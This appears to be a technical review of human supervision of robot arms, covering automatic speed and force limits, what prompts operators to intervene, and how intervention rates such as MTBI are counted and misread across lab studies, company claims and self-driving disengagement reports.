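An automatic limit doesn't have to wait for a human reaction. Suppose software checks the arm's position against a workspace boundary and starts braking within 10 milliseconds of the arm crossing it. With the same 0.1-second braking time, an arm moving at half a metre per second stops within 3 centimetres, compared with 34 centimetres when the average surprised person stops it. Engineers have to set the boundary at least 3 centimetres from whatever it protects, and the limit doesn't protect a bottle inside the permitted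 area.

A speed limit also helps the operator, because it shortens every distance in the table. Engineers long ago set such limits for people who program robots at close range. The American standard of the 1980s allowed 25 centimetres per second, which Helander and colleagues call clearly arbitrary. A Japanese guideline set the limit at 14 centimetres per second, based on an experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues. At that speed, the arm travels about 20 centimetres during a slow reaction of 1.42 seconds, and a programmer's face might be 20 to 30 centimetres away. The same calculation applies to objects near the arm, such as a glass rack. In *A study of human performance in the event of an unexpected robot motion*, Beauchamp (1989) recommended a maximum of 17 centimetres per second for robots without a dead-man switch, a control that stops the robot when the operator lets go.

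Slowing a robot down may not make a task take much longer. In *Tortoise and the Hare Robot* (Rea, Rahmani and colleagues, 2017), people steered a remote robot through an obstacle course. When its top speed was lower, they had fewer collisions and less workload, and their runs took only slightly longer. They were driving the robot themselves, so the benefit may differ for someone who supervises a policy.

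Force limits act after contact. The Franka arms on the NimbRo robot measure torque at each joint, so the controller can stop them when something unexpected happens. Haddadin (2008) tested automatic collision detection and reaction at speeds up to 2.7 metres per second and found that it kept contact forces far below levels dangerous to people. In *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), a robot with touch-sensitive skin took at most 0.29 seconds to react to a collision. Reactions slower than 0.2 seconds occurred in gentle contacts, where the estimated force averaged 60 newtons against a limit of 280.

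Equipment needs its own thresholds, however, because a force that is harmless to a person's arm may break a thin glass tube. None of these limits would stop a robot from gently setting a power bank on a cooktop.

### Two laboratories' precautions

Chen and colleagues had a person watch every trial on a physical Franka arm with an emergency stop within reach, while workspace boundaries kept the arm in its calibrated area. They also made the props harmless. They disconnected the power strip from the mains and used it only to sense contact at low voltage, replaced the baby with a soft mannequin, and left the cigarette unlit. A late stop would therefore have done little harm. But the protocol called for a person to supervise 3,000 trials, 100 for each of 15 instructions with each of two versions of the policy.

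Sandhu, Sick and colleagues (2026) tried to remove most of that labour in *ScaleEvals*. A vision-language model generates each new task based on the objects on the table, and the policy attempts it without anyone resetting the scene. Automated checks reject unsafe tasks before the robot starts. The model's prompt prohibits tasks that involve cutting, pouring, throwing or lifting more than half a kilogram. Acrylic barriers keep objects within the robot's reach, exclusion zones and limits on speed and force constrain the arm, and a person can intervene remotely. If an arm has a hardware problem, a program alerts the operator on Slack.

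Active human work fell from four hours to five minutes per 100 attempts. In one series of 530 attempts, people intervened five times, though that count doesn't separate dangerous movements from other problems. At five minutes per 100 attempts, nobody watches most of the movements, and a message about a broken arm arrives after the damage. The equipment's safety therefore depends mainly on the barriers, the automatic limits and the choice of tasks. Chen and colleagues had more need of a supervisor because they deliberately tested hazardous tasks, which Sandhu and colleagues exclude.

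### Taking over a robot hand

Sometimes stopping the robot isn't enough, and the operator has to steer it out of trouble. With a robot hand, taking control can itself make the robot drop what it is holding. Suppose the robot is holding a clip with its thumb and finger 3 centimetres apart, while the operator's relaxed fingers are 8 centimetres apart. If the system starts copying the operator's hand directly, the robot's fingers open to 8 centimetres and the clip falls. *Hand-in-the-Loop* calls this sudden change in pose a gesture jump. Matching the operator's pose to the robot's before the takeover is harder than with a simple gripper, because each robot hand in the experiments has 21 movable joints.

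HandITL, the method in that paper, copies changes in the operator's hand instead of its position. The operator wears motion-tracking gloves and triggers the takeover with a foot pedal. At that moment, t₀, the system records the shape of both hands. From then on it tries to satisfy

r(t) − r(t₀) = h(t) − h(t₀)

where r runs from the robot's wrist to one of its fingertips and h is the matching line on the operator's hand, scaled to the robot's size. At t₀ both sides are zero, so the robot's hand stays as it is. If the operator then closes a finger by a centimetre, the robot does roughly the same. The software looks for joint angles that come closest to this while keeping the fingers from colliding, avoiding sudden changes and helping the thumb and finger meet in a pinch.

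The arms work similarly when the operator shares control with the policy. The system measures how fast the operator's wrist has moved over the last 0.04 seconds and adds a smoothed version of that motion to the policy's command. The addition fades to zero when the operator holds still.

Two operators tested the takeover while the robot held either an electric drill or a bread clip, with ten trials per task and three takeovers in each. Direct switching often made the robot drop the object or release the drill's trigger. HandITL kept a stable grasp in nearly all trials, and its one failure with the clip happened after the handover because of the operator's own handling. HandITL cut the average jump in the joint commands by 99.8% with the clip and by about 99% with the drill.

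A separate test measured how well operators worked once they had control. Picking up and placing small parts took 42.8 seconds on average with HandITL and 52.9 with direct control, and failed grasps over ten trials fell from eight with direct control to one with HandITL. Results with the drill were mixed. Operators picked it up slightly faster with HandITL but pulled the trigger in only eight of ten trials, compared with all ten under direct control. HandITL maps finger movements a little differently and gives no sense of touch, so operators sometimes needed a moment to adapt.

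## What makes operators step in?

Operators step in when the robot is about to do something dangerous, but also when it is making no progress or has picked the wrong object. The reason matters for protecting equipment, because an operator who responds mainly to slow progress may fail to stop an arm that is moving quickly and without hesitation before it hits something.

Early research on learning from interventions didn't look closely at what the operator had noticed before stepping in. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) presents a method for improving policies during deployment. The method takes an intervention as a sign that the robot has made a mistake or performed poorly, and treats the robot's movements just before the intervention as lower-quality examples. Later studies examined the timing of interventions more directly.

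### Stalled progress

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar et al., 2026) recorded when people took over from a simulated robot arm. Eight participants, all familiar with steering robots remotely, each supervised the arm while it learned three tasks, for a total of 24 training runs and about 2,000 attempts. They watched two camera views and could take control at any time with a desktop controller.

To analyse the takeovers, the researchers needed to know how well the robot was doing at each moment. They trained a successful reference policy for each task and used it to estimate the value of every situation. Since the robot earns a reward only when it succeeds, the value depends on how far away success is:

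V(s) ≈ γ^d

Here s is the current situation, d is the number of steps the reference policy would need to finish, and γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, an arm 50 steps from success has a value of 0.61, and one 40 steps away has a value of 0.67. An arm that starts 50 steps away and moves back and forth for ten steps stays at 0.61. Progress is the current value minus the value a few steps earlier.

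Takeovers tended to follow a plateau or fall in value, and this pattern appeared for every participant and in every task. The robot's latest action was about as good when people intervened as when they didn't, so people seem to respond more to a run of unproductive movements than to a single bad one.

Teegavarapu and colleagues then built a model in which an intervention becomes more likely when recent progress falls below a threshold. On held-out data, the model caught 61% of interventions, but operators intervened at only 17.5% of the moments it flagged. It still did better than a rule based on the quality of the latest action, which caught 45% of interventions and was right in 11% of its flags, and better than random guessing at the actual intervention rate, which scored 8.4% on both measures.

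The experiment's design may have produced part of this result. The researchers introduced participants to an intervention protocol, and the paper says they stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or progressing too slowly. If the protocol told them to do this, we would expect them to respond to a lack of progress. The simulated arm also couldn't break, and the reward didn't penalize collisions, so an arm that knocked a glass off the table on its way to the target would still count as making progress.

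### Were the corrections better than the robot's actions?

The person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, a range that probably reflects differences between participants. An action counts as better if it has a higher estimated value, assuming the reference policy takes over straight afterwards. For example, the person's action is better if it would leave the arm 39 steps from success and the robot's would leave it 40. If there were no real difference between the two, the figure would be about 50%, so the low end of the range is close to chance.

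The researchers also measured how much a poor action delays success. They divided the number of steps to success after the chosen action by the number after the best available action, so a perfect action scores 1. Demonstrations, in which a person performs the whole task, averaged 1.91, and interventions averaged 3.16. If success were 20 steps away after the best action, it would be about 63 steps away after an intervention with that average score. Measured from start to finish, 83% of takeovers made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30.1% left the robot further from success than when the person took control.

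These scores measure only time, so they are little help in judging whether an intervention protected anything. An operator who lifts a tube out of a rack before trying again moves away from success and scores badly, even if the tube would otherwise have broken. The participants also could move, open and close the gripper but couldn't rotate it. They sometimes had a different plan from the policy's, such as grasping an object from the other side.

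If nearly a third of takeovers leave the robot worse off, steering it is risky when the operator doesn't understand the situation. Stopping the robot avoids that risk, as long as holding still is harmless.

### Effort, stakes and trust

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, ask the reader to imagine a household robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. A person is likely to step in because the robot may break the jar. With a plastic jar, the same movement matters less. To describe the decision, they use a probit model, a standard formula for a noisy choice between two options. In simplified form it is

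P(intervene) = Φ(H − R − c)

where H is the value of what the operator would do, R is the average value of what the operator expects the robot to do, and c is the effort of intervening. The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. When the expected gain, H − R, exactly equals the effort, the probability is 50%. Above that point the operator is more likely to step in than not.

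Suppose steering the arm around the glass jar is worth 10 points. The operator thinks the robot has a 30% chance of hitting the jar, worth 0, and a 70% chance of missing it, worth 10, so R is 7. If the effort is 2, the probability that the operator steps in is Φ(10 − 7 − 2) = Φ(1), or 84%.

If the jar is plastic and knocking it over is still worth 8, R rises to 9.4 and the probability of an intervention falls to 8%. For the glass jar, an awkward controller that doubles the effort to 4 cuts the probability from 84% to 16%. The operator's beliefs matter just as much. Someone who thinks the chance of a collision is 5% will intervene about 7% of the time, even if the true chance is still 30%.

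Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model with ten people and a physical WidowX arm that had to put an octagonal block through a matching hole in a box. The participants first watched three attempts to learn what the robot could do, and nobody told them how often to intervene. The intervention rate was around 30 to 40%. The paper doesn't define the unit, but it is probably the share of time steps, because the model makes a prediction for each one. Always predicting "no intervention" would therefore be right 60 to 70% of the time. The model did better than both this baseline and a neural network trained on interventions from earlier rounds.

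The study supports using the formula to predict interventions. It doesn't show that people weigh damage against effort, because everyone did the same task with the same block and controls. The study also adjusted the effort term for each task instead of measuring it.

Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model uses only the current situation, whereas a person may wait to see whether the robot fails in a recoverable way. Teegavarapu and colleagues found a similar limitation, although they tested a simpler rule based on the latest action, not the probit model. The two accounts may be compatible. As a robot keeps fumbling, the operator presumably expects less of it, so R falls until the gain from intervening is worth the effort.

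An earlier experiment did vary the stakes. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), people watched a robot clear water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Before each pick-up, they could let the robot continue or move the object themselves, which earned no points. They gained 3 points if the robot succeeded with the glass and lost 9 if it failed, so letting it continue was better on average only if its chance of success was above 75%. For the can, they gained 2 points or lost 4, which put the threshold at 67%. They lost no points if the robot dropped a sealed bottle.

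In a model fitted to the choices of 222 online participants, people intervened most often for the glass, less often for the can and least often for the bottles. They also became less likely to intervene as their trust in the robot grew, especially for the glass. In a later experiment with 20 people and a physical robot, the robot started with the glass for one group. For the other group, it started with the bottles and left the glass until last, which cut interventions on the glass by 71% and eliminated them for the can.

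This is good evidence that people guard fragile things more closely, though the robot handled the objects in a planned order and participants knew from the points exactly how much each loss mattered, which someone supervising a learned policy usually has to guess. The robot also succeeded every time, so the participants' growing trust was justified. With a less reliable robot, success on sturdy objects could make an operator careless about fragile ones.

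Trust in a robot can also carry over to a dangerous object. In an experiment in *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), people could let a robot pass them objects or fetch the objects themselves. The researchers wanted participants not to trust the robot with a knife, but after the robot had handed over scissors successfully, only one person in 15 stepped in to fetch the knife.

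### Novices and experienced operators

Experience affects how long operators wait before stepping in. For *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, showed 27 people four recorded runs of a simulated tracked robot exploring tunnels. Because the runs were recorded, everyone saw exactly the same movements until they stepped in. The robot ran exploration software rather than a learned manipulation policy, so the results may not carry over to robot arms.

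The participants were staff and doctoral students from CSIRO and Monash University. Afterwards, the researchers used survey answers to classify 11 as novices, 11 as intermediate and five as experienced. Each participant saw a three-dimensional map with the robot's planned route, its camera images and its status. The goal was to explore as much of the tunnel as possible in a limited time. Participants could intervene once per run by placing a waypoint on the map to tell the robot where to go, which ended the simulation.

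Each run contained a planned failure. In three runs the robot got stuck, once in a narrow tunnel, once at a dead end and once near an obstacle after a steep slope. In the remaining run it went back through a long tunnel it had already explored, ignoring a shorter new one. The researchers measured each person's timing against a reference point set ten seconds after the robot became stuck.

Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups, whose interventions came closer to the planned failures. The tunnel had a larger effect than the person's experience (effect sizes of 0.31 and 0.10). The evidence for the effect of experience is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.006 suggests, because the analysis appears to treat all 108 interventions as independent, although each person contributed four.

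After every run, participants explained why they had intervened. The researchers grouped the explanations into the robot's behaviour, elapsed time and the surroundings. One novice wrote, "The robot was stuck near a wall." An intermediate participant had waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved a problem in that time. An experienced participant intervened in one run because the robot was navigating inefficiently, but after another run thought it would probably have corrected itself. None of the explanations quoted in the paper mentions damage, and the remarks about walls and obstacles describe a robot that is stuck rather than about to crash.

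Jiang, Sikka and colleagues tested whether the interventions helped by continuing the simulation from each waypoint. The robot covered more ground with help from intermediate or experienced participants than with help from novices or no help. Novices' help made no significant difference, and some of their waypoints made things worse. In the run where the robot chose the wrong tunnel, it did better alone than with human help, and only a few participants spotted the mistake.

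Novices nevertheless rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for experienced participants and 4.2 for intermediate ones, though only 19 of the 27 participants answered. Most participants said they would prefer the robot to ask for help.

Five experienced people are too few to establish how experts behave. Allowing only one intervention per run may also have changed people's timing, since anyone who intervened early couldn't do so again if a later problem arose. The study measured only waypoint placement. The interface had an emergency stop, but the researchers had told participants to help by placing waypoints, so the results can't show when someone would have stopped the robot out of fear for its safety.

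The novices lost exploration time by stepping in early, and exploration time was all that the study scored. Their habit might look better if the robot could break something, since a few unnecessary stops would be a minor loss compared with a wrecked gripper.

### When operators have orders to hold back

Some operators see a problem and leave the robot alone because their instructions require it. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, trained policies by trial and error on two physical arms, with a person ready to take over. They wrote an operating procedure for that person:

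1. For the first three to five attempts, steer the robot through the whole task.
2. After that, if the arm goes badly off course, don't intervene. Let it explore until the attempt runs out of time.
3. If the same serious deviation happens twice in the same place, step in earlier on the next attempt, at the point where the deviation first began.
4. If the robot fails five attempts in a row, demonstrate the whole task again.

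Their example of a serious deviation is a gripper that should be moving towards a trash bin but wanders off in an unrelated direction. An impatient operator would bring it back. Zhao and colleagues found that correcting even minor mistakes made the policy too reliant on help and slowed its training. The robot also has to try alternative actions and experience their results, which takes time because a physical arm moves slowly and has many possible movements to explore. A further reason was fairness. The researchers were comparing several training methods, and an operator who helped one method more than another would have distorted the results. (Whether interventions improve a policy is a separate question.)

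The procedure relies on safety boundaries to make exploration acceptable and has no step for imminent damage. In a USB insertion task, for example, the gripper could rotate freely but could move only within a space of about 7 by 11 by 13 centimetres. The socket was inside that space, so if the operator waited for the attempt to time out, the arm could press the plug against the socket until one of them broke. A laboratory that adopts the procedure should add an exception for hazards.

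Zhao and colleagues admit that operators can't follow the procedure strictly and describe it as a guideline. Even as a guideline, it makes the records harder to interpret, because a long stretch without interventions may mean that the robot was behaving well or that the operator was waiting for a bad attempt to end.

### Fear of damage or impatience?

Most of this evidence is about impatience. Participants in *Q-OIL* and the CSIRO study supervised simulated robots that couldn't break anything, and both tasks emphasised progress. The *MILE* study used a physical arm but didn't report why people intervened. The wine-glass experiment gives the clearest sign that a possible loss makes people step in, but it doesn't show how often that happens in ordinary robot work.

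Records of interventions on real hardware could show why operators step in if they listed the reason for each intervention. *Cortex 2.0* (2026), a developer's evaluation of its own warehouse robot system, comes close. It defines three conditions for human intervention on its physical arms: a collision with the surroundings, the robot itself or the other arm; a deadlock, in which the robot repeats movements without making progress; and a scene that the policy can no longer recover from, such as one with tangled objects.

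Across four tasks, the three competing policies needed 334 interventions in total and the developer's own system needed none. The paper doesn't divide the 334 among the three conditions, though its task descriptions suggest many had little to do with damage. When the robots sorted screws, people stepped in if a screw rolled out of reach, if the robot kept grabbing at one it couldn't get, or if it put one in the wrong compartment. But 207 of the interventions came from sorting items and trash from a cluttered box, where the paper reports frequent collisions with the walls. Collisions could therefore have caused a small or substantial share of the interventions.

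*WildOS* (2026), which tests a robot that searches for objects outdoors, separates the reasons operators step in. In one experiment, the operator intervened if the robot had stayed within a 10-metre radius for more than 60 seconds without getting closer to its goal. If the operator had to stop the robot to prevent a collision, the run counted as a failure. No run failed that way, so every intervention in that experiment was a response to lack of progress. This result applies to one navigation robot and can't be extended to arms working among glassware.

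Automatic supervisors can keep similar records. The software in *Body and Soul* (2026) distinguishes stalls from dropped objects, unsafe motion and wrong targets. It intervened in 46 of 48 scenes that the robot failed to complete with or without supervision. Only 35 of the 48 triggered a stall alert, so the software intervened in at least 11 scenes without one.

People have stopped robots over actual or feared damage, as in the halted GPT-6 Astra trials and the robot dog's charge at a glass door. But researchers are more likely to describe a dramatic stop than a routine one, so these cases can't be used to estimate what share of interventions happen for this reason.

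The two motives also overlap. *UniIntervene* (2026) trains software to detect the slow, unproductive motion that would otherwise lead a person to take over. In its examples, this motion occurs during contact or while the robot tries to regrasp an object. An operator who takes over out of impatience when the arm is wedged in a socket may also prevent damage to the socket.

Operators who step in only when they lose patience with a stalled robot will be too late to prevent a fast collision, a sudden drop or the damage from a power bank placed neatly on a cooktop, because the robot seems to be making good progress until the damage happens. Laboratories could find out how often operators catch such cases by having them record a reason for every stop, such as feared damage, a stall, a wrong target or a scene that needs resetting. They would have to allow more than one reason per stop, because a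 jammed arm is both a stall and a hazard.

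## How often do operators intervene?

In one company's test, a robot needed an intervention every 46 seconds. Another robot, at the University of California, Berkeley, ran for an average of eight hours between interventions. The robots, tasks and counting methods all differed. The company counted every failed attempt, whereas at Berkeley software handled most problems and people handled only the rest. An intervention rate therefore means little without its unit and counting rules.

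### Four ways to count

The simplest measure is the share of episodes (attempts at a task) in which the operator intervenes at least once. An episode with one brief stop therefore counts the same as one that the operator steered from start to finish.

The share of time under intervention captures that difference. Kim and colleagues, in their June 2026 survey, define a general intervention rate that can be written as

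ρ = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/T) Σₜ m(i, t)

Here N is the number of episodes, T is the number of time steps in an episode, and m is 1 during an intervention and 0 otherwise. The inner sum gives the share of one episode spent under intervention, and the outer sum averages those shares. Every episode has equal weight, regardless of length. If the operator intervenes for 30 seconds of a one-minute episode and not at all in a nine-minute episode, the average is 25%, although the operator was active for only 5% of the ten minutes.

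In this definition, m is 1 both when the robot stops and when it asks for help. A two-minute wait for someone to fetch a missing part therefore adds 60 times as much to the rate as a two-second stop that prevents damage to a gripper.

Calculating a share of time requires a log of who was in control at each moment. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes training across 96 robots, in which every frame of a successful attempt is stored with a label showing whether the policy or a person supplied the action. These labels are enough for the formula, but a rate based only on successful attempts would leave out any attempt that ended with an emergency stop.

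The other two measures are interventions per hour and the mean time between interventions (MTBI), which is operating time divided by the number of interventions. Each is the reciprocal of the other, so eight interventions per hour is an MTBI of 7.5 minutes. If there are no interventions, the hourly rate is zero and the MTBI is undefined.

An invented log shows how far the four measures can diverge. Over one hour, a robot arm makes 20 attempts, each three minutes long, at packing laboratory glassware. The operator intervenes in four of them:

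- In attempt 3, the operator cancels a movement towards the table and holds the arm still for 3 seconds.
- In attempt 8, the arm fumbles with a lid, and the operator nudges it five times for 3 seconds each.
- In attempt 12, the arm keeps missing a bottle, and the operator takes over for 90 seconds.
- In attempt 17, the arm swings towards a glass rack. The operator presses the emergency stop, and the robot is back in operation 12 seconds later.

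That makes eight interventions, lasting 120 seconds in total. The table also shows the result if the operator logs the five nudges as one intervention. It includes a second day as well, on which the operator intervenes only once, to steer the arm through a whole attempt.

| Measure | First day | First day, nudges logged as one | Second day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of episodes | 20% | 20% | 5% |
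| Share of time | 3.3% | 3.3% | 5% |
| Interventions per hour | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| MTBI | 7.5 minutes | 15 minutes | 60 minutes |

Logging the nudges differently doubles the MTBI, although the robot did the same thing. On the second day, three of the measures improve considerably while the share of time gets worse. A manager deciding how many robots one person can look after needs the share of time, and probably the hourly rate too, because each interruption takes attention away from the other robots. Only two of the first day's eight interventions prevented a collision, which none of the four measures shows.

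Percentages are easy to misread when a paper doesn't say what they are a share of, as with the 30 to 40% in the *MILE* study. *ARMADA* (2025) reports that its intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of further training. If that rate is a share of time, the drop would save the operator about 14 minutes in every hour, but if it is a share of episodes, the drop could save much less.

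### What a run without interventions can prove

Suppose a robot runs for 300 hours and nobody has to intervene. The true rate could still be well above zero. If interventions occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in t hours is

P(none) = e^(−λt)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability drops to 5%. Solving e^(−λt) = 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/t, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 hours, the bound is 0.01 interventions per hour, or one per 100 hours. At that rate, 300 hours would produce three interventions on average, but about 1 in 20 such runs would have none.

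Showing that the robot's intervention rate is below one per 1,000 hours would require running it for about 3,000 hours without an intervention, or 75 weeks at 40 hours a week.

The calculation assumes that nothing relevant changes during the run. If a laboratory updates its policy halfway through, it can't add the two halves together, because the new version may have new faults. Interventions also tend to cluster. A badly placed bin can cause ten in a row, followed by none for days. The bound applies to interventions, not hazards, so we can't infer anything about how the robot behaved from 300 hours without an intervention if nobody was watching.

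### Three interventions in 24 hours

The eight-hour figure comes from *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025), a system that tests policies around the clock on an inexpensive WidowX arm. After each attempt, a vision-language model classifies the result as a success or failure from a camera image, and a second learned policy resets the scene. If repeated resets or motor restarts fail, the software messages an on-call operator on Slack.

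In one 24-hour run, the arm made about 850 attempts at opening or closing a drawer, and a person had to intervene three times. This gives an MTBI of eight hours, with interventions in at most 0.35% of attempts. The operator checked the objects, put them back in place and, if the motors had failed and the arm had fallen onto the table, moved it back to its starting position. Because there were only three interventions, the 95% interval for the true rate, calculated as above, is wide, from about 0.6 to 8.8 interventions per day.

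The share of time taken up by interventions depends on whether it includes only the person's work or also the robot's waiting. Zhou and colleagues assume that each reset takes one minute, so the person works for three minutes, or 0.2% of the day. But the robot also has to wait for the person to respond, which they assume takes 30 minutes by day and eight hours at night. They estimate that this leaves about 19 of the 24 hours for testing, so the robot is idle for roughly a fifth of the day. Kim and colleagues' formula would count all of that waiting, because it includes requests for help.

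The three interventions also leave out most of the events that matter for the equipment. When a motor fails, for example because the arm has hit something, the software restarts it and repeats the attempt. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 attempts to put a plastic eggplant in a toy sink and found that many included a motor failure caused by hard contact with the surroundings. Someone standing beside the arm might have stopped some of those movements, which would have raised the intervention rate and prevented some of the motor failures.

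So the figure measures how often the automation could not fix a problem itself. That helps a laboratory plan its night shifts, but it is a poor measure of how roughly the policies treated the arm. The reports sent to users are more informative because they list motor restarts as well as human interventions. Zhou and colleagues suggest reducing motor failures with a more compliant controller, which gives way on contact.

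### An hour of continuous work

Most tests of robot policies start each attempt from a prepared scene. *Habilis-β* (2026), a paper by Tommoro Robotics about its own VLA, instead has the robot repeat a task for an hour, starting each attempt from whatever state the last one left behind. The paper reports tasks completed per hour and mean time between interventions (MTBI). It counts an intervention when the robot fails to finish a task within a time limit or when the operator ends the attempt, for example with an emergency stop.

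In the physical test, a humanoid robot took one item from a bin with each hand and dropped both into a box moving past on a conveyor. The company's model completed 124 tasks in one hour with a mean time between interventions (MTBI) of 137.4 seconds, or about 26 interventions. The older π0.5, trained on ordinary demonstrations, completed 19 tasks with an MTBI of 46.1 seconds, or about 78 interventions.

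The company's model had an advantage in that comparison because it had also been trained on unstructured play and on recordings of people repeating the task without a break. When π0.5 was trained on the same kinds of data, its MTBI rose to 94.6 seconds, or about 38 interventions in an hour. If interventions are independent and the two models had the same true rate, a gap at least as large as that between 26 and 38 would still appear in about one comparison in six, so one hour per model is too short to determine which needs fewer interventions.

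Every failed attempt counts as one intervention, so the MTBI is a count of failures adjusted for time. This follows from the reported success rates. If 124 tasks succeeded and 26 attempts ended in an intervention, the success rate is 124 out of 150, or 82.7%, which matches the figure in the paper. The same calculation works for π0.5, with 19 successes out of 97 attempts. A robot that picks up the wrong number of items and can't correct the mistake in time therefore lowers the MTBI as much as one that the operator has to stop before it breaks something. A timeline in the paper marks timeouts and aborts separately, but the MTBI combines them.

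The time limit affects MTBI too. In the company's simulated tests, the limit was 15 seconds for two tasks and 30 for the third, an average of 20. Another model, GR00T N1.5, succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts and had an MTBI of 20.4 seconds, so a robot that failed every time would score about 20 seconds. Doubling the limits would roughly double that score without improving the robot.

A faster robot can also need more interventions per hour even when it fails a smaller share of its tasks. When Tommoro trained its model on demonstrations with the uneventful stretches sped up, simulated output rose from 250.5 to 572.6 tasks per hour and the success rate rose slightly, from 76.8% to 78.5%. But the MTBI fell from 72.4 to 39.2 seconds, so interventions were needed nearly twice as often. On these averages, the robot completed about five tasks per intervention before the change and six after it.

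### Factories, warehouses and homes

Companies that deploy robots usually publish output or success rates, and those that mention interventions often omit information readers need. All the figures below come from the companies or from press reports of their claims.

Physical Intelligence (2026), which develops π0.5 and its successor π0.6, published accounts by two firms that use its models. Weave runs laundry-folding robots, including some in a San Francisco laundromat, and remote specialists step in when necessary. Adding Weave's own data to the model's pretraining halved interventions per full load of laundry. Comparing this per-load rate with an hourly rate would require knowing how long a load takes.

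The other firm, Ultra, packs orders in warehouses and reports one full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of time, as in Weave's chart, remote staff were in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. That could be one long takeover or about 200 five-second corrections. Ultra filmed the shift for publication, so it may have gone better than most.

Both firms describe interventions mainly as quality control. Weave's specialists step in to get "presentable final folds", and Ultra's make sure orders are correct. Their figures may include some stops to prevent damage, but neither firm reports those separately.

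Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes a humanoid that loaded sheet-metal parts for welding at a plant in South Carolina. Figure counts an intervention each time a human must pause or reset the robot, and it aimed for zero per shift. The robot worked ten-hour shifts, ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts.

However, Figure gives the goal without the result. If the robot had met the goal in every shift, the 95% upper bound would be about one intervention per 417 hours, which would be impressive for a humanoid. The statement implies there were some interventions, since it credits "every intervention logged" with shaping the next model. Nobody outside the company can calculate a rate without knowing how many there were.

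In May 2026, Figure streamed its newer robots sorting packages. The trade publication OODA Loop reported that they had sorted 88,000 packages after about 72 hours, with no remote operators. The website Live in the Future reported a final total of nearly 250,000 packages in about 200 hours, without a hardware failure. If nobody intervened in those 200 hours, the upper bound on the intervention rate is one per 67 hours.

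Glitchwire, another website, quotes Figure's chief executive as saying that the software resets automatically if a robot gets stuck or encounters a situation unfamiliar to its policy. A robot with a fault walks off to maintenance and another takes its place. Neither event requires a person, so a record of zero human interventions could still include any number of resets and replacements.

For home robots, success rates are easier to find than intervention rates. Market Business News reports that Figure's robots completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, according to results the company published on 17 September 2026. This figure doesn't show how many of the other 44% ended because someone stopped the robot. A rival company, 1X, plans to let owners of its NEO robot schedule remote supervision for difficult chores. For these sessions, the share of time under human control would be a better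 measure than the number of interventions, because one booking could mean an hour of human control.

### The record from self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have a much longer public record of interventions than robot arms. From 2015, California required companies testing them on public roads to report disengagements and their causes. A disengagement occurred when the software detected a failure and handed over control, or when safety required the driver to take over immediately.

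The number of interventions depends on what is counted. Google's first report covered about 424,000 miles and listed 341 disengagements. In 272 of them the system had detected a failure, and in the other 69 the driver had taken over for safety. Google then simulated what would have happened if those drivers had done nothing, and concluded that the car would have hit something in 13 cases.

The main criticism of these reports is that companies count differently. Each company had to judge which takeovers were necessary for safety, so a firm that reported every doubtful case looked worse than one that left them out. Test routes also differed, and a mile on an empty suburban road is easier than one in central San Francisco. In 2020 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, said publicly that the measure gave no relevant insight into how well its cars drove. Publishing the numbers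 also gives companies an incentive to improve their record by telling drivers to wait longer before they take over, which makes testing more dangerous.

### What a low rate can mean

A low intervention rate is good news only if the operator would have stepped in when something went wrong. The relationship is roughly

r = h × p + n

where r is the number of interventions per hour, h is the number of hazards the policy would cause per hour without intervention, p is the share that the operator stops in time, and n is the number of interventions for other reasons, including false alarms.

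Suppose a policy would cause ten hazards an hour and n is zero. An attentive operator who stops 90% of them intervenes nine times an hour and lets one through, while an inattentive operator who stops 30% intervenes three times and lets seven through. A much safer policy, with 3.3 hazards an hour, would also produce about three interventions an hour under the attentive operator, so a low intervention rate alone can't show whether the policy is safe or the operator is inattentive.

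The setting may also keep the intervention rate low. Market Business News reports that BMW described additional safety barriers and partitions in its account of the Figure trial, and the robot handled a limited range of parts at a fixed station. Operators would probably need to intervene more often if the same robot worked in a cluttered kitchen.

Automatic limits can also lower the intervention rate. In *AutoEval*, a boundary around the workspace keeps bad policies from damaging the robot or the scene. The low intervention rate there depends on both the policy and the boundary, so someone who moves the policy to a robot without the boundary shouldn't expect the same rate.

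The intervention rate also depends on the operator's instructions. An operator told to let the robot explore, as in Zhao and colleagues' training procedure, will have a low rate however badly the arm behaves. A high rate isn't always bad, since an unnecessary stop does little harm compared with a wrecked gripper.

To interpret an intervention rate, a reader needs to know which risky actions the operator failed to stop. A laboratory could report collisions, drops, motor failures and repairs over the same hours. Success rates don't provide this information, because a robot can finish its task and still do damage. As Kim and colleagues point out, it can also fail safely if it detects the risk early and avoids harm.

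In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) call for safety measures that grade failures by severity, and for continuous evaluation instead of a single assessment. The paper proposes a research agenda and doesn't test such a measure. A laboratory whose operators record a reason for every intervention could start by counting those made because of danger separately from those made to help a stalled robot.

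In the invented log, for example, two of the eight interventions prevented collisions, and the other six helped with a lid and a bottle. Suppose a new version of the policy handles lids and bottles perfectly but swings towards the table or the rack twice as often. The operator now intervenes four times an hour, always to prevent a collision. The overall rate has halved and the MTBI has doubled, from 7.5 to 15 minutes, although the glassware is in more danger. This could easily happen in practice. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people often step in when progress stalls, so the combined rate may mostly reflect how smoothly the robot works.

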